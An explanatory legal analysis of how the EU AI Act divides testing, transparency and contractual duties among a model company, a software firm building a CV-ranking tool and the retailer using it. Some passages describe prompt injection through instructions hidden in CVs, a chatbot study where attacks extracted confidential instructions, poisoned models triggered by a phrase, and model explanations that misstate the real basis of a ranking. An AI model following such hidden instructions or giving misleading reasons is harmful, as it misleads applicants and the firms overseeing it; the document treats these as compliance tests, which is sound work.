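Under Article 10, if a firm develops a high-risk system without techniques that involve training a model, the data quality rules apply only to its test data. The Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps this rule. Punzi and colleagues apply it to a tool that only sends prompts to another company's model.

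The model inside the tool learned from data, but the rule refers to the development of the system, and the software firm trained nothing while developing it. If the firm fine-tuned the model on old applications, the rules on training data would cover those applications.

Test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the place and setting where the customer will use the system. If many of the retailer's applicants write in Polish, the firm needs Polish CVs in its test set.

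The firm may need sensitive information, such as ethnicity or health, to check for bias. The new Article 4a allows this exceptionally, when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. One condition is that the sensitive data do not reach other parties. This is difficult for a firm that tests through an API, because everything it sends goes to the model company. It could keep the ethnicity labels on its own computers and send only the CVs, but a CV can itself reveal a disability or trade union membership. Invented CVs avoid the problem and are probably the safer starting point.

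The maker of a hiring tool does its own conformity assessment. Under Article 43, makers of systems in every Annex III area except biometrics check their own quality management system and technical documentation, then declare that the product complies. The hiring tool's test results may therefore go unread outside the company until an authority asks for them. AI in a medical device instead follows the procedure in medical device law, which often involves an independent assessor.

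### A toolkit of 488 questions

The November 2026 study by Punzi and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to work through these requirements for a hiring tool. Researchers at three universities in Pisa wrote it with AI developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, where six of the 15 authors work.

The team began by agreeing on terms and a scenario in which a general-purpose model from another company extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into numbers that represent its meaning, and helps to score each applicant. The system ranks the applicants, and recruiters make the final decision. Nobody trains or fine-tunes the model. The team chose this case as a stress test because a large part of the product is hidden from the company that makes it.

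The team then broke Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 requirements and wrote 1 to 22 questions for each, 488 in all. Researchers and bank staff revised the questions together. Developers answer them with evidence such as test reports, and compliance staff judge whether the evidence meets each requirement. Finally, the team looked for information that a firm would lack because another company made the model.

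Many of the questions are more concrete than the articles behind them. In paraphrase, they include:

- Do you assume that similar qualifications from different countries are equivalent?
- Could a postcode or a gap in employment stand in for a protected characteristic?
- Is the test sample large enough to give statistically significant results for each group?
- If you rely on another company's API, how do you stop its changes from producing inconsistent results?
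- Can you deal with "white-fonting", where an applicant hides text in a CV by making it white?

The study also compares the evidence that firms can collect with any model and the extra evidence that an open model allows.

| Question | With any model | Extra with an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool discriminate? | Comparison of results across groups; tests with simulated applicants | Results on benchmark datasets |
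| Which parts of a CV affect the score? | Prompt templates; tests that remove one item at a time | Analysis of how much weight the model gives each feature |
| How does the tool calculate the score? | The supplier's description of its model; reasons for the chosen metrics | Scoring algorithms and intermediate steps |
| Can recruiters interpret the score? | Explanation methods applied to the output | Explanation methods applied to the model's internal representations |
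| What happens if the model fails or changes? | Version control, fallbacks and monitoring | Tests that detect worse results after a change |

The table overstates the difference in places. A firm without a model's weights can still use an API to run a benchmark or check whether results have worsened after an update. The advantages of an open model are that the firm can inspect its internals and keep a copy that nobody else can alter.

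Punzi and colleagues attribute the information gap partly to trade secrecy. They say it also arises because model companies have most of the expertise, computing power and resources for evaluation, and more bargaining power than their customers.

This is a design study of a single scenario with no user tests, so there is no evidence yet that teams with the toolkit build fairer products or find more faults than teams without it. The bank's staff took part, but job applicants and civil society groups did not. The questions cite Article 10(5) on sensitive data, which the Omnibus replaced with Article 4a. The toolkit is useful mainly for showing what evidence a firm needs, and firms still have to decide what counts as a good enough answer.

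### What the software firm can test from outside

In the running example, the software firm can answer some of the questions without help from the model company.

Accuracy is the clearest case. The firm can collect CVs, ask experienced recruiters to rank them, and compare their rankings with the tool's. The main difficulty is getting enough CVs from each group. If the tool misreads 10% of 400 test CVs from applicants over 55, the true error rate for that group probably lies between 7% and 13%. With only 40 CVs, it could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%, which is too wide a range to show whether older applicants fare worse than others.

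The firm can also test for bias by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name or age and checking whether the scores differ. It can also remove one item at a time, such as a career break, to see how much it affects the score. Paul and Nandy ran a similar test on a financial advice chatbot, using 500 queries that differed only in what they implied about the user. The chatbot's advice differed significantly between groups on three of eight measures, including how strongly it recommended a course of action.

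The firm can test resistance to manipulation in the same way, by hiding instructions in CVs and counting how often the tool follows them. In Paul and Nandy's chatbot study, 23% of 200 attacks extracted the chatbot's confidential instructions and 8% produced advice it was supposed to refuse.

### What only the model company knows

Some other requirements depend on facts that tests are unlikely to uncover. Article 15(5) requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data. A poisoned model might behave normally until it meets a particular phrase. The firm would notice only if one of its test CVs contained that phrase, so it needs to know how the model company screened its data and protected the model.

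The firm also needs to know about planned changes to the model. It can detect a change by running the same CVs through the tool every day, but by then the tool has already ranked real applicants with the new version. Only the model company can warn the firm in advance or explain what it changed.

Known faults are the third example. Article 9 requires the firm to analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks. A model company with thousands of business customers hears about failures that a single customer might take years to encounter. Article 25 gives the firm some right to this information, though a weaker right than the buyer of a finished system has.

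One of the toolkit's questions is whether the explanation shown to recruiters accurately reflects how the score was produced. A language model can rank someone fifth and give a plausible reason that had no influence on the ranking. The firm may have no way to check for this, and the model company may not either.

### How much does the gap matter?

Paul and Nandy think that technical papers on the Act, including an earlier version of their own, often overstate what downstream firms must do. Under the Act, the model provider must publish a summary of the web-scale text used to train the model. A firm that builds on that model does not have to document the text, only what the firm itself controls.

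Their software follows this division. For the original training data, it checks only that the model provider's summary exists in machine-readable form. It requires much more detail about the data the firm used for fine-tuning, and about any documents the product searches when answering a question.

The chatbot study gives this argument some support. The chatbot searched 84,000 documents and answered 12,000 queries a day. A manual audit had found eight compliance problems, and the software found the same eight. They included missing records about fine-tuning data, no tests against attacks, and human review of only 50 responses a day. The company could have found and fixed all eight without asking the model's maker for anything.

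This result has several limitations. The chatbot ran on a small model that the company had fine-tuned, so the company may have had more access to the model than a customer of a closed API would. Paul and Nandy tested only two systems, and the second, a marketing tool, was not high-risk. The manual audit and the software could also miss the same problems, since neither was likely to detect a poisoned model. Finally, checking that a training summary exists does not show that it is informative.

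Still, their argument narrows the gap that Punzi and colleagues describe. For accuracy, bias and manipulation, tests of the finished tool are better evidence than documents about the model, because the results depend on how the firm uses the model. The firm most needs the model company's help with poisoning, planned changes and known faults. It would do better to press for information on those three topics than to demand everything in Annex XI.

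### Who retests when the model changes?

When the model company updates the model behind its API, the software firm has to retest the ranking tool, even though it did not choose the change and may have had no warning. The duty comes from Article 9, which treats risk management as a continuous process, and Article 15, which requires consistent performance throughout the tool's life.

The model provider's duty covers only the model. If the model has systemic risk, a provider that has signed the GPAI code must update its report to the AI Office when a change could undermine its earlier conclusions about risk. Other model providers only have to keep their documentation up to date.

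A firm can retest its system without repeating the conformity assessment. It needs a new assessment only after a substantial modification that it did not plan for in the first one. Punzi and colleagues give the example of replacing the underlying model's architecture with a new version, which could count as such a modification. Their toolkit includes questions about which tests of bias, robustness and accuracy the system must pass after any modification, and whether the firm records the old and new versions, the date, the reason and the person who made the change.

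The firm could keep a fixed set of CVs and run them through the old and new versions before switching. It should compare the shortlists as well as the overall accuracy. Two versions can agree with recruiters equally often and still reject different people, and the new version's mistakes might fall mostly on one group.

When a model company retires a version, the firm has to finish this testing before the old model becomes unavailable. The Act sets no minimum notice period. The toolkit includes a question about fallback mechanisms. A second model from another supplier would keep the tool running, but the firm would need to test the tool with that model too.

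Firms can also alter a product's behaviour without changing the model. The company behind the chatbot in Paul and Nandy's study rebuilt its document collection every week. Over six weeks, three rebuilds raised the share of made-up answers on a fixed set of 500 questions from 3.2% to 7.1%, and nobody reassessed the system.

Paul and Nandy see this as a blind spot in Article 43 because they assume that a change that leaves the model's weights unchanged is not a substantial modification. But the Act's definition does not mention weights, and an unplanned rebuild that more than doubled the error rate could well qualify.

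The proposed remedy makes sense on either reading. Software monitors the documents, prompts, fine-tuning and pattern of answers for changes. Lesser changes trigger an automatic retest within four hours, and more serious ones also trigger a human review within 48 hours. Signs of a new capability trigger a full reassessment.

### Few standards so far

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write the technical standards that should eventually set out how firms can measure "appropriate" accuracy or check data for bias. The European Commission then reviews each standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal if it accurately reflects the law. Authorities then presume that a firm that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

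The first standard written to support the Act is EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. The Commission listed it in October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, meaning a company's written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. A firm that follows it will have a sound procedure for setting test thresholds but will still have to choose the thresholds itself.

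Other standards are running late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that the standards bodies adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to have the key ones ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. One measure was to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts.

The delay may affect makers of regulated products most. Some product safety laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer whose product counts as a high-risk AI system can use that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for such systems. Without a full set, it has to use an outside assessor. The maker of a hiring tool can assess its own product even without those standards, but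 it then has less assurance that an authority will later accept its methods.

### What testing costs

Few reliable cost figures exist. The Commission estimated in its 2021 proposal that meeting the high-risk requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Those estimates predate the Act's chapter on general-purpose models and are a weak guide to the cost of testing a product whose maker cannot inspect the underlying model.

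More recently, Paul and Nandy reported that a manual audit of their chatbot took 72 hours, while their software and the people reviewing its findings needed 18. People spent 14 of those 18 hours examining the failures that the software had flagged, so automation mostly saved time on collecting evidence. The full set of checks added about 45 minutes to each release.

These figures cover one audit of one product and leave out the work of fixing the problems. The software does not address the quality management system, the conformity assessment procedure or registration. Punzi and colleagues do not report how long it takes to answer their 488 questions. At half an hour each, the questions would take 244 hours, more than three times as long as the chatbot's manual audit.

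The Omnibus lets smaller companies scale their quality management system to their size and use a simplified technical documentation form, which the Commission has yet to produce. Their products must still meet the same standard, so a start-up's ranking tool has to be as accurate and robust as a large company's.

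## What must a business do that only uses the finished system?

The retailer in the hiring example has its own duties as a deployer, even though it did not train the model or build the ranking tool. The Act does not require it to test the tool before using it. A deployer's duties are light for most software and much heavier for high-risk systems, but the heavier ones do not start until December 2027.

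### An ordinary tool

Most of the AI tools a retailer uses, such as a chatbot that drafts emails or programs that translate product descriptions and forecast sales, are probably not high-risk. The Act does not require the retailer to keep logs for these tools, appoint people to oversee them or explain their output. The retailer must not use them for a prohibited practice, and it could become a provider if it gives one of them a high-risk purpose.

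Article 4 on AI literacy applies whatever the tool's risk class. It originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have only had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

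The duty still covers contractors who operate AI on the retailer's behalf, and a retailer that does nothing breaches it. The measures must take account of what people already know and who the system affects. A short course on what the email chatbot gets wrong would probably be enough for office staff, but recruiters who use the ranking tool need more. The Commission must publish practical examples.

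For many ordinary tools, that is all the Act requires of a deployer. The main additions come from Article 50.

### Who tells people that they are dealing with AI?

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 and divides its duties between the system's provider and the deployer, with exceptions for some law enforcement uses. The table follows the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

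| Situation | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| People interact directly with a chatbot, voice assistant or agent | Provider | Design it to tell them that it is AI, unless this is obvious |
| A system generates or manipulates text, images, audio or video | Provider | Mark the output in machine-readable form and make it detectable |
| A system recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric data | Deployer | Inform the people exposed to it |
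| A business uses AI to make a deepfake | Deployer | Disclose that the content is artificial |
| A business publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest | Deployer | Disclose it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone has editorial responsibility |

If the retailer buys a customer service chatbot, the vendor must make the bot identify itself as AI. The Commission does not accept a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions, or a vague label such as "assistant". One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but a bot that gives financial advice or talks to children is likely to need reminders. If the retailer's own engineers built the bot, the retailer would be its provider and would be responsible for the notice.

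The Commission would limit the exception for obvious cases to situations where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI. One of its examples is an internal assistant used by properly trained staff who know that it is AI. The provider of such an assistant can't know how well the deployer has trained its staff, so it depends on the deployer for that information.

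Article 50 does not protect job applicants if the ranking tool works in the background, because the European Commission excludes decision-support systems whose users see only the output and cannot interact with them. From December 2027, the high-risk rules will require the retailer to tell applicants about the tool. Until then, the AI Act does not require anyone to tell them that software ranked their CVs, although data protection law may.

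Deepfakes are a more immediate concern for a retailer because the Commission defines them broadly. Its examples include a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees and a product image that makes the goods look better than they are. A photo of a real product against an AI-generated background is not a deepfake if it doesn't mislead people about the product.

The Act's definition of a deep fake covers content that resembles "existing" people, objects or places. The Commission extends this to anything that could plausibly exist, so a fashion retailer would probably have to label realistic pictures of invented models wearing its clothes. This reading supports the aim of preventing deception, but it goes beyond the usual meaning of "existing", and a court might not follow it.

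The business that decides to use AI is the deployer and has to add the label. The retailer is the deployer if its own marketing team generates the pictures, but the agency is the deployer if the retailer commissions an advertisement and leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI.

The rule on published text will affect retailers less often, because an ordinary product description is hardly a matter of public interest. A public warning about contaminated food probably is, but the retailer would not need to label an AI-written warning if an employee checked it and the company took editorial responsibility for it.

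*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, gives the example of a shop whose cameras read customers' expressions to choose which advertisements to show. The shop must tell customers that AI is analysing their emotions, which may be as simple as putting up a sign.

### Where the model company's watermark helps

A watermark is a hidden signal in generated content that software can detect. Article 50 requires the provider of a system to mark its output, but the European Commission notes that the article does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models. A company that sells only access to its model therefore has no duty under Article 50 to mark what its customers' products generate. The Commission encourages such companies to add marks anyway, partly because this helps downstream providers comply.

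Suppose a software firm sells the retailer a tool that makes advertising images with another company's model. If the model already adds a watermark, the firm may rely on it but must still be able to show that it meets the Act's standard. The watermark has to survive common alterations as far as is technically feasible, and people who see the image must have a way to check for it. The firm therefore needs the model company to explain how the watermark works, what destroys it and how the public can detect it.

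The model company's mark may also cover only some kinds of content. 高 reports that OpenAI uses SynthID watermarks and C2PA, a standard for recording where a file came from. By August 2026 OpenAI had extended both to audio but not yet to text, which it planned to add later. A firm using OpenAI's models to generate text then would have needed another way to mark it.

The retailer cannot use the provider's invisible watermark as its deepfake label, because the European Commission requires a disclosure that people can see or hear without special tools. The image needs both the provider's watermark and a visible label from the retailer.

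The Commission exempts some output from marking, including spelling corrections, translations and source code, but not summaries. The ranking tool's scores are exempt because they are short sequences of numbers. If the tool also writes a paragraph on why each applicant suits the job, the software firm probably has to mark that paragraph. The exemption for internal business output covers only strictly technical material that stays inside the company.

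Providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the other Article 50 duties had no grace period, so deployers have had to label deepfakes since August. Morgan Lewis, another law firm, advises deployers to ask their suppliers how they mark content. That is sensible, but Article 50 does not give deployers the right to an answer.

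The European Commission approved its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) in July 2026, but the cover note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), postponed their application until formal adoption in all languages. By 5 November, the guidelines' web page described them as adopted and offered 23 language versions.

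### What changes when the tool is high-risk

Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers of high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page summarises the main ones. The table applies these main duties to the ranking tool.

| The retailer's duty | What it needs from the software firm | What may have to come from the model company |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use | Permitted uses and known limits | Restrictions in the acceptable use policy |
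| Assign competent people to oversee the tool | What a score means and when to distrust it | Known weaknesses, such as poor results in some languages |
| Check the input data it controls | Formats, languages and types of job that the firm tested | Maximum input size |
| Monitor the tool | Expected accuracy and signs of a fault | Notice of changes to the model |
| Keep logs for at least six months | Access to logs, or a way to export them | Records of requests, if only the model company has them |
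| Report risks and serious incidents | A contact and an investigation | Whether the model caused the fault |
| Inform workers and affected people | Confirmation that the tool is high-risk, and what it does | Usually nothing |

The information in the last column has to reach the retailer through the software firm, mostly in the instructions for use.

Overseers must have "the necessary competence, training and authority" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). A junior recruiter who isn't allowed to overrule the tool's ranking would not qualify. The retailer decides how to organise the work, but it would be wise to have someone read a sample of low-ranked CVs as well as the shortlist, because anyone the tool wrongly rejects will be among the applications that nobody would otherwise open.

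The retailer's duty on input data covers only the data it controls. It can't control what applicants write, but it writes the job description that the tool compares with their CVs. If that description requires a degree the job doesn't need, the tool may exclude suitable people even when it works as its maker intended.

The retailer must keep only the logs under its control. Many businesses use such tools over the internet, so the records may be on the software firm's servers, and a retailer that controls no logs may have nothing to keep. The software firm must keep logs for at least six months, but also only those under its control. Neither has to keep records held solely by the model company.

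If the retailer has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the tool and tell the supplier and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the software firm, then the authorities. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the tool could count. The retailer does not have to tell the model company, which will learn of the problem only if the software firm reports it.

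The Omnibus added Article 4a(2), which allows but does not require deployers to use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to check for bias. They must meet the same strict conditions as providers. The retailer could tell the software firm that the tool ranks one group lower, but it could not send the ethnicity records behind that finding.

Employers must inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system at work, for instance if the retailer ranks its own staff for promotion. They must separately inform anyone the system makes or helps make decisions about, including outside applicants. The European Commission allows deployers to combine this second notice with one under Article 50. Article 2(11), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets member states pass laws that protect workers more strongly and encourage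 collective agreements that do so.

Article 26 may not apply to a retailer that uses an older system. The grace period in Article 111(2) covers all "operators" of such a system, including deployers. According to a recital in the amending regulation by the European Parliament and Council, a system's age depends on when the first unit of that type and model went on the market. A retailer could buy the ranking tool in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26 if the software firm first sold it before December 2027 and has not significantly changed its design since. Software that runs on frequently updated models may not often meet the second condition.

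### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to evaluate people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

The retailer does not need this assessment for its ranking tool, but a city council that bought the same tool would. The retailer would need one if it used AI to decide which customers could buy on credit.

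The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it may affect and how it could harm them. It also covers human oversight and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The council can answer most of this itself. When assessing the risks, it must consider what the software firm disclosed in the instructions for use, and it may use an assessment the firm has already made. If the firm has never tested the tool on older applicants, the council can identify age discrimination as a risk but can't say how likely it is.

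On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, with an explanatory notice. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, deployers must use the final version and send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules. They must also update the assessment when the facts change. The notice covers how their duty relates to the provider's. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office has invited deployers to try the template on their own systems.

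The Omnibus reduced the paperwork by letting deployers refer to, or copy from, the impact assessment they have already made under data protection law.

### How a request for an explanation travels

Suppose 300 people apply for a job at the retailer, and recruiters read only the 30 CVs that the tool ranks highest. The retailer rejects the applicant ranked 84th, who asks why.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system. It covers most of the systems listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must also consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. A job applicant who was rejected on the basis of such a system's output and suspects age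 discrimination would probably qualify.

An applicant who does not know about the tool has no reason to send a request, so the right depends on the retailer's notice under Article 26.

The retailer can explain the tool's role without outside help. It knows that the tool compared CVs with the job description, that the applicant ranked 84th and that nobody read the applications ranked below 30th. It could not refuse to explain because a human made the final choice, since Article 86 is not limited to fully automated decisions.

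Explaining why the applicant came 84th is harder. The better reading of the Act is that the retailer must give at least the main factors behind the score, and it will usually need the software firm's help to identify them. The retailer might argue that the ranking was the main element of its decision and that it need not explain the score. But if the ranking alone kept the applicant off the shortlist, an explanation that omits the reasons for the ranking is not very meaningful.

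The software firm owes the applicant nothing under Article 86, which binds only deployers. Its instructions must help the retailer interpret the output, but the Act sets no procedure for questions about one person. If the tool shows the main factors behind each score, the retailer can pass them on. Otherwise, the firm could remove items from the CV one at a time, as in its bias tests, and might find that a two-year career break lowered the applicant's ranking by 60 places.

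That test requires the original CV, the job description and the same version of the tool. If the applicant asks after seven months, the logs may be gone. The model company may also have withdrawn the version that produced the score, in which case a new test would show only how the current model treats the CV.

If the software firm can't find the answer, it can ask the model company, but it has a weak legal claim to help. The documentation under Article 53 describes the model in general and contains nothing about individual applicants. The written agreement under Article 25(4) covers help that the firm needs to meet its own obligations, but the duty to explain the decision is the retailer's. The firm could argue that it needs the help to write adequate instructions, but that argument is stronger for general questions about the model than for a question about one CV.

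The model company may not know the answer anyway. It can confirm which version of the model ran and perhaps supply a record of the request. But it did not choose the job criteria or the cut-off, and it may be unable to trace why its model ranked one CV above another.

Punzi and colleagues argue that missing information about the model makes it harder for deployers to oversee a system, which in turn affects the people assessed with it. In their view, the Act's technical requirements for providers can make the right in Article 86 more effective. In this example, though, the applicant would learn more from the software firm's own tests than from the model company. The request is most likely to stall between the retailer and the software firm, unless the tool was designed to produce explanations of its scores or their contract requires the firm to help.

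It is unclear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes a hiring tool high-risk, does not apply until December 2027, so an employer could reasonably argue that no hiring tool is legally high-risk yet. Until then, a rejected applicant has a firmer basis in data protection law, although the right it gives to information about automated decisions mainly covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

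## What can contracts shift between model providers and their customers?

A contract can settle who does the work of complying with the AI Act and who pays for it. With one narrow exception, it cannot change which company answers to the regulator, because the Act assigns roles according to what each company does. The software firm in the hiring example could sign a contract calling it a "reseller", but it would still be the provider of the ranking tool, because it built the tool and sells it under its own name. It could also pay a consultancy to write its technical documentation, but the authorities would still pursue the software firm if the documentation were inadequate.

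Article 33 states this principle expressly for notified bodies, which independently assess some high-risk products. They may subcontract parts of an assessment but remain fully responsible for the work.

A contractual ban on high-risk use has similar limits. If the retailer ranks applicants with an office assistant whose terms forbid that use, the vendor may be able to sue or close the account, but the retailer can still become the provider of a high-risk system.

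### The exception for rebranded systems

Under Article 25(1)(a), in the text from Osborne Clarke, a business that puts its name on an existing high-risk system becomes its provider, "without prejudice to contractual arrangements stipulating that the obligations are otherwise allocated". Suppose the retailer offers the ranking tool to its franchisees under its own brand, and its contract with the software firm leaves the documentation and conformity assessment to that firm. The quoted words could have two effects.

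The words might mean only that the software firm does the work while the authorities still treat the retailer as the provider. But companies can divide the work that way anyway, so on this reading the words add nothing, and it would be odd to find them in only one of the three triggers. The other reading is that the software firm remains the provider. That gives the words a purpose, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 25(2), which ends the original provider's role whenever one of the triggers occurs and has no exception for contracts. It would also make a regulator's choice of whom to pursue depend on a private document.

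Until the Commission publishes its guidelines on Article 25, the retailer would be wise to assume that it is the provider. It should still get the division of duties in writing and check that the software firm has done what it promised.

### What one large model company's terms contain

OpenAI's terms for business customers show in detail how one model company divides work and risk. The relevant documents are the *Usage policies* (OpenAI, 2026), in force since 20 November; the *Service terms* (OpenAI, 2026), updated a week earlier; and the Services Agreement, cited here in its May 2025 version. OpenAI has since revised the agreement. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded a version dated 1 December 2025 that was online in May 2026. An automated summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* gives the same liability cap as the older version.

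| Subject | OpenAI's terms | Effect on the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes uses | No automation in areas such as employment, credit or education without human review | The retailer needs people to review the results |
| Customer's responsibilities | The customer answers for its users and must judge whether output is accurate and suitable | The software firm has to do the testing |
| Documentation and testing | The service will materially match its documentation; one security audit report a year on request | No promise about accuracy or bias in ranking CVs |
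| Changes | Email notice if an update materially reduces functionality; five business days to decide whether to leave | No promised warning of an update that only changes the rankings |
| OpenAI's indemnity | Covers intellectual property claims, with exclusions | No cover for discrimination claims |
| Customer's indemnity | Covers other people's claims related to the customer's application | The software firm pays if an applicant sues OpenAI over the tool |
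| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months; does not limit indemnities or cover gross negligence | The firm can recover little if the model fails |

Other companies' terms have some of the same features. xAI (2025), which makes the Grok models, holds a customer responsible for the employees and contractors who use its services on the customer's behalf. State of AI, an unsigned online compilation, lists Anthropic's liability cap as the greater of six months' fees and $100, based on terms from 2024 and 2025. This figure is second-hand, and Anthropic may have changed it since.

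### Where the terms are stricter than the Act

In the earlier example, 300 people applied for a job at the retailer, and its recruiters read only the 30 CVs that the tool ranked highest. The AI Act requires competent human oversight of the tool, but it does not require anyone to read every CV. The rule on human review in OpenAI's policy covers decisions that materially affect a person's "consequential interests" in employment, and rejecting 270 applicants without anyone reading their CVs could well breach it.

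The software firm would face the consequences first because the account is in its name. Under the Services Agreement, OpenAI may suspend a customer that violates its policies, and a suspension would stop the tool for every employer that uses it. The firm should therefore put the same rule in its contract with the retailer and check that recruiters follow it.

Another clause in the policies forbids evaluating individuals based on their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data", and gives profiling as an example. If profiling means the same here as in EU law, the clause would forbid most hiring tools, even with human review. OpenAI is very unlikely to have intended this, since the policies list employment among the areas where human review makes automation acceptable. But because the firm has built its business on the model, it should ask OpenAI to confirm this in writing. OpenAI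 also grants some customers exceptions case by case.

The policies also prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing safeguards without defining either, but the software firm needs to check whether instructions hidden in CVs can manipulate its tool. The policies permit model evaluation and product development, so the firm is probably allowed to test its own product. A test that tries to break the underlying model is riskier, and the firm should get permission first.

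The policies also make it harder for the firm to leave its supplier. To become less dependent, the firm might train its own small ranking model on the large model's scores. But OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' output, expressly including scores and rankings, to train models intended as substitutes for OpenAI's, unless the customer's agreement allows it.

### Do these terms rule out high-risk use?

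The vendor of a finished AI system can avoid the duty to help under Article 25(2) by clearly specifying that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. OpenAI's employment rule doesn't seem to do that. A hiring tool remains high-risk even when a human makes the final choice, so a policy that allows such tools with human review permits at least some high-risk uses.

The wording on health is closer to an exclusion. OpenAI's service terms state that the company does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating health problems. Yet its usage policies allow customers to automate medical decisions with human review, and it sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare. A company that wanted to rely on the exclusion would have to explain how it is consistent with such policies and products.

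Under Article 25(4), a company that supplies a model for a high-risk AI system must help the system's maker comply with the Act. Schnurr argues that the parties cannot waive this duty but can settle its scope and form, provided that the maker can still comply. They could agree, for example, that the supplier answers ten technical questions a month and gives 60 days' notice of a new version. An "as is" clause could not remove the duty altogether.

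The standard terms reproduced here would be a poor substitute for such an agreement. Their audit clause covers security, and the audit reports are confidential. The software firm may show them to its staff and contractors, or to an authority where the law requires it, but not to the retailer. The clause on changes covers updates that reduce functionality. A new version that reads CVs better on average but scores older applicants lower would not obviously count as such an update.

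### Who bears the cost when something goes wrong?

Suppose the software firm pays the model company €4,000 a month. A faulty update scrambles the rankings for two weeks, and the firm refunds its customers €300,000. Under terms like OpenAI's, the firm could normally recover at most 12 months' fees, or €48,000. It might recover nothing, because the terms also exclude lost profits and other indirect losses in most cases. The firm would first have to show a breach, and the main warranty is only that the service matches its documentation.

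The cap applies to both parties, but its exceptions favour the model company. If a rejected applicant sued the model company over the ranking tool, the firm's uncapped indemnity would require it to pay the damages and legal costs. OpenAI's indemnity for infringing output is also uncapped, but it covers only intellectual property and doesn't apply where the customer has modified the output or combined it with products from elsewhere, which is the case for most software built on an API.

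The retailer may ask the software firm to cover discrimination claims from applicants. The firm can agree, but it cannot pass that cost on to the model company under these terms. A small firm that gives a large customer generous terms and accepts a large supplier's standard terms carries the risk from both contracts. Insurance or a liability cap in its contract with the retailer would limit the software firm's loss.

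A contract can also require one company to reimburse another for a regulator's fine, although national law may prevent this. The regulator would still fine the company that had the duty.

### Templates

Article 25(4) lets the AI Office publish voluntary model terms for contracts between makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. The AI Office had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper. Any terms it publishes must be free of charge and take account of the needs of particular sectors. Schnurr suggests they set out, for each high-risk duty, which information a supplier publishes, which it shares in confidence and which it gives to a trusted third party.

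In the meantime, companies can draw on two main sets of clauses. One is a set of EU model clauses for public bodies that buy AI. A group of procurement specialists wrote them with the Commission's support and released a first version in September 2023. They are optional, as JD Supra's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* explains, and a buyer can use them as guidance or attach them to an existing contract. The EU's standard clauses for sending personal data abroad, by contrast, have a basis in data protection law.

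The procurement clauses are for a public buyer and its supplier, so Punzi and colleagues seem optimistic in seeing them as a way to reduce unequal bargaining between model companies and the firms that build on their models. If a city council bought the ranking tool, the clauses would govern its contract with the software firm but would not bind the model company. The firm could therefore promise the council information that it has no contractual right to obtain. To avoid this, it would need matching terms in its contract with the model company.

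The revised clauses have other weaknesses. The official commentary acknowledges that they are not a complete contract, but Sanchez-Graells argues in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that it gives little help with fitting them into one. The clause on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity barely changed, apart from a new cross-reference to the AI Act, so a council would still have to work out for itself how accurate a hiring tool should be.

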